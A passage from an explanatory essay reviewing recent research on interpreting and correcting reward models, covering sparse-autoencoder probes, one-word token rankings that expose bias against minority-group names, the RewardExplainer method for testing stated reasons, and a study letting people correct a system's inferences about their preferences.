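Both designs rely on the features being a good representation of what a network has computed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with *probes*, small classifiers that predict something about a text from a language model's internal state. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page, and trained some probes on autoencoder features and others on the raw internal state.

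The researchers expected features to help most when training data was poor. They tested small datasets, unbalanced ones and ones with wrong labels, as might happen if some users gave random feedback. For a fair comparison, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then checked whether adding feature-based probes to the options improved the results. On average, adding the probes didn't help in any of these conditions, and it made results slightly worse when there was plenty of clean data.

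Ordinary logistic regression again did better on average when probes were tested on unfamiliar kinds of text. A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. It was not active at all on the French phrase, though its description didn't mention English. A reward model with a feature like that could treat speakers of two languages differently, and its readable weights wouldn't show it.

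Features did help the researchers find problems in datasets. One task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, and the best features included one that was active mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. But an ordinary probe on the same task was also most active on punctuation, so the team could have found the fault without an autoencoder.

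Kantamneni and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss sparse autoencoders. Probing is only one use for them, and even perfectly accurate features might offer little advantage there. An ordinary probe gives one broad signal, while an autoencoder can separate several and rank them, and tools for labelling its features already exist. They also cite a 2025 study in which feature-based probes did better on safety-related data, although it compared them only with probes that used a single token. In their own tests, feature-based probes improved when they could use the whole text, beating ordinary probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks, but this fell to 8.7% once the researchers improved the ordinary probes in a similar way.

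SARM's results are a partial answer, since a trained autoencoder clearly beat an untrained layer of the same size. But Kantamneni and colleagues' main lesson is that features can look useful until someone compares them with a strong, simple alternative, and SARM was not compared with an ordinary reward model of the same size. The features used to summarise preference datasets also predicted votes less well than the raw embeddings did.

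Even a feature with a good description may not be useful for changing a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and scored each autoencoder on interpretability and usefulness. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure usefulness, they amplified a feature while the model wrote, and a judge rated whether the text showed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

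The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of autoencoders on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. τ was 0.298, so if there were no ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also the more useful one in about 65% of pairs. When they considered only the features that most affected the model's predictions, the relationship disappeared.

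This is less of a problem for SARM's scores than for its effects on a chatbot. Changing a weight always changes the score according to the formula, even if nobody understands the feature. But developers edit a reward model to change a chatbot, and nobody can tell from the formula what the chatbot will learn from the new scores.

### Ranking every one-word answer

Most reward models in use have no readable parts, so researchers have to study their outputs. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". A token is a word or part of a word, and each vocabulary has between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them.

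Two models from the same developer ranked answers very differently. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The other put "freedom" and "opportunity" there. The first model's lowest-ranked answers were slurs and words for violence. The second's were mostly fragments of computer code, though its second-lowest answer was "homosexuals".

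Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of minority groups appear unusually often in replies that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, the model learned from contributors' votes against hateful replies to penalise the names of the groups those replies attacked. Contributors could not have noticed this from their votes, and it might not show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

The researchers then compared the models with people's choices, using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick the higher-ranked of two things. The data included 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users about some 7,500 items. The average τ between the human ranking and a model's was 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two models. People ranked the item "Black people" about 203rd, while its average rank among the models was 6,591st. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the site's visitors don't represent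 the public and saw pictures that the models didn't, but a gap that large is still hard to excuse.

ArmoRM, one of the ten, gave its highest score on the EloEverything items to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Named attributes evidently don't guarantee sensible preferences, although the attribute scores might have helped someone trace the source of this preference.

The wording of the question also affected the results. When the question was about the "best" thing, most of the models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. When it was about the "worst", half of them did the reverse. Christian and colleagues worry that asking raters only which reply is better could leave reward models less able to tell bad replies from terrible ones.

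The rankings are completely faithful because they consist of the model's own scores. But chatbots rarely answer in one word, and these rankings don't explain why a model prefers one full reply to another.

### Testing a stated reason

A language model can suggest why a reward model preferred one reply, but the suggestion may be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each suggested reason by editing the replies. If the reason is "answers the question directly before giving context", an editing model adds a direct answer to the lower-scoring reply and removes the direct answer from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the lower-scoring reply's score rises and the higher-scoring reply's score falls.

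He and colleagues also used these tests for training. They first taught a small language model to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o. The small model then wrote several reasons for each pair of replies, and they trained it further to favour reasons that passed both tests over those that did not. The trained explainer can suggest reasons for a new pair without any editing.

The evaluation used 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three reasons per pair. The range in the table covers explainers built from three language models.

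| Reward model | GPT-4o's reasons that passed both tests | RewardExplainer's |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral | 38% | 43–45% |

Before the further training, the explainers' pass rate on FsfairX was only 32–33%, so learning from the tests helped. But more than half of the reasons still failed. And if an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a quarter of meaningless reasons would pass both tests by luck.

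The effects in the two directions can also differ greatly despite a pass. In one example, a user asked whether a MacBook has three legs or four. Adding a clarification of the question raised the weaker reply's score by 5.56, while removing one from the stronger reply lowered its score by only 0.33.

The edits may also change more than the reason describes. When a user asked why cattle can fly, the weaker reply contained a muddled sentence suggesting that cattle have wings. The editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. This counts as evidence that the reward model gives higher scores to direct answers, but the edit also added a clear, correct answer. Two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should, but human checks would be more convincing.

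He and colleagues then looked for features that RM-Mistral might reward even though they don't make a reply better. From 50 pairs, they identified six, including padding, repeating the user's details and adding precise-sounding margins of error. They added these features to rejected replies and trained the reward model to keep rejecting those replies. Its score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on identifying the features.

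A contributor could learn from RewardExplainer that the model rewards padding, but not whether contributors wanted padding. RewardExplainer also gives the contributor no way to object.

### Showing people what a model inferred

In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), after a person chooses between two options, the system describes in words what it would infer about their tastes, and the person can correct that inference directly.

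The difficulty is that two options differ in many ways at once. Somebody who picks one film over another might care about the humour, the director or the length, and a model that represents each film with 4,096 numbers has thousands of possible explanations. The method therefore looks for a few named dimensions that people are likely to care about. For films, it works like this:

1. Software picks pairs of films, some similar and some very different.
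2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each film over the other.
3. The language model groups the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour, and describes the two ends of each.
4. The language model compares pairs of films on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into a score for every film.
5. A regression finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best predicts those scores.

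The last step connects each name to the model's own representation. The system can then describe any pair of films by how far apart they are on each of the ten dimensions, a list the formula calls u. It estimates a person's weights θ by minimising:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\, u_t^{\top}\theta\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

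The first term is the usual loss on the person's T choices, where σ is the logistic function and y_t is 1 if they picked the first option and 0 otherwise. The second term discourages large weights. The third pulls the weights, with strength μ, towards θ̄, which the system calculates from the person's corrections.

Suppose humour is the only dimension, and someone has made one choice, picking a film that scores 1 point higher on it than the alternative. With λ = 0.5 and no corrections, the best weight is about 0.68, which indicates that they like funny films. They then say they are indifferent to humour, which makes θ̄ zero. With μ = 2, the weight drops to about 0.18, so the choice still has some influence, but much less than before.

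### Two experiments with corrections

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices, and a third of the participants did nothing else. After each choice, the rest also saw three inferences on the dimensions where the options differed most. Half of them could keep or remove each inference, and the other half could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

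The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices. For participants who only made choices, they compared the named dimensions with the same number of random directions. For participants who also made corrections, they compared the named dimensions with and without those corrections. This second group also saw two summaries of their tastes, one from each version of the model, and rated which they preferred on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the version with corrections.

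| Participants | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Preference for the corrected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | +8.1 | not tested |
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, choices only | +6.8 | not tested |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The named dimensions did much better than random ones, but that is a weak test. A stronger test compared them with principal components, the unnamed directions that capture as much of the variation between options as possible. The named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. The readable model was therefore no less accurate than an unreadable one of the same size. Neither comparison included a model that could use all 4,096 numbers.

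Corrections improved accuracy in three of the four groups. The gains came mostly when the model had seen few choices. As it saw more, the versions with and without corrections became similarly accurate. The accuracy figures come from settings that the researchers tuned after the sessions. During the sessions, the model followed corrections too closely, so participants worked with a less accurate version than the one in the table.

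The exception was the film group that could only keep or remove inferences. When someone removes "likes action films", the formula treats that person as indifferent, even if they hate action films, so it may have misrepresented some people's tastes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same option worked best for dilemmas.

That group still clearly preferred the summary based on their corrections, and rated its predictions more highly too. A summary that repeats what someone has just said will look right to them, even if it doesn't predict their choices any better. Other studies found that correcting a model could slightly lower people's trust in it, but here people were correcting statements about themselves, which they know best.

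The ten or fifteen dimensions also leave out most of the differences between options. They captured 15% of the variation between dilemmas, 15% between films, 17% between wines and only 6% between chatbot replies. Much of the rest may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, which would explain why the named dimensions did as well as principal components. But the figure for chatbot replies is low even for a model of that size, since the best fifteen directions would have captured about 43%. The named dimensions for replies, such as clarity and conciseness, also overlapped more than those for films or wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test chatbot replies or wines with participants, so it's unclear how well people could correct a model of what they want from a chatbot.

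Each participant edited a profile of their own tastes rather than a shared model. A language model had chosen the dimensions, which were the same for everyone in an experiment, and participants could change only their own position on each one. A developer who wanted to train a single reward model on these corrections would still need a rule for aggregating them, and opposite tastes could still cancel out. However, every contributor could then read in plain English that the pooled model had got their tastes wrong.
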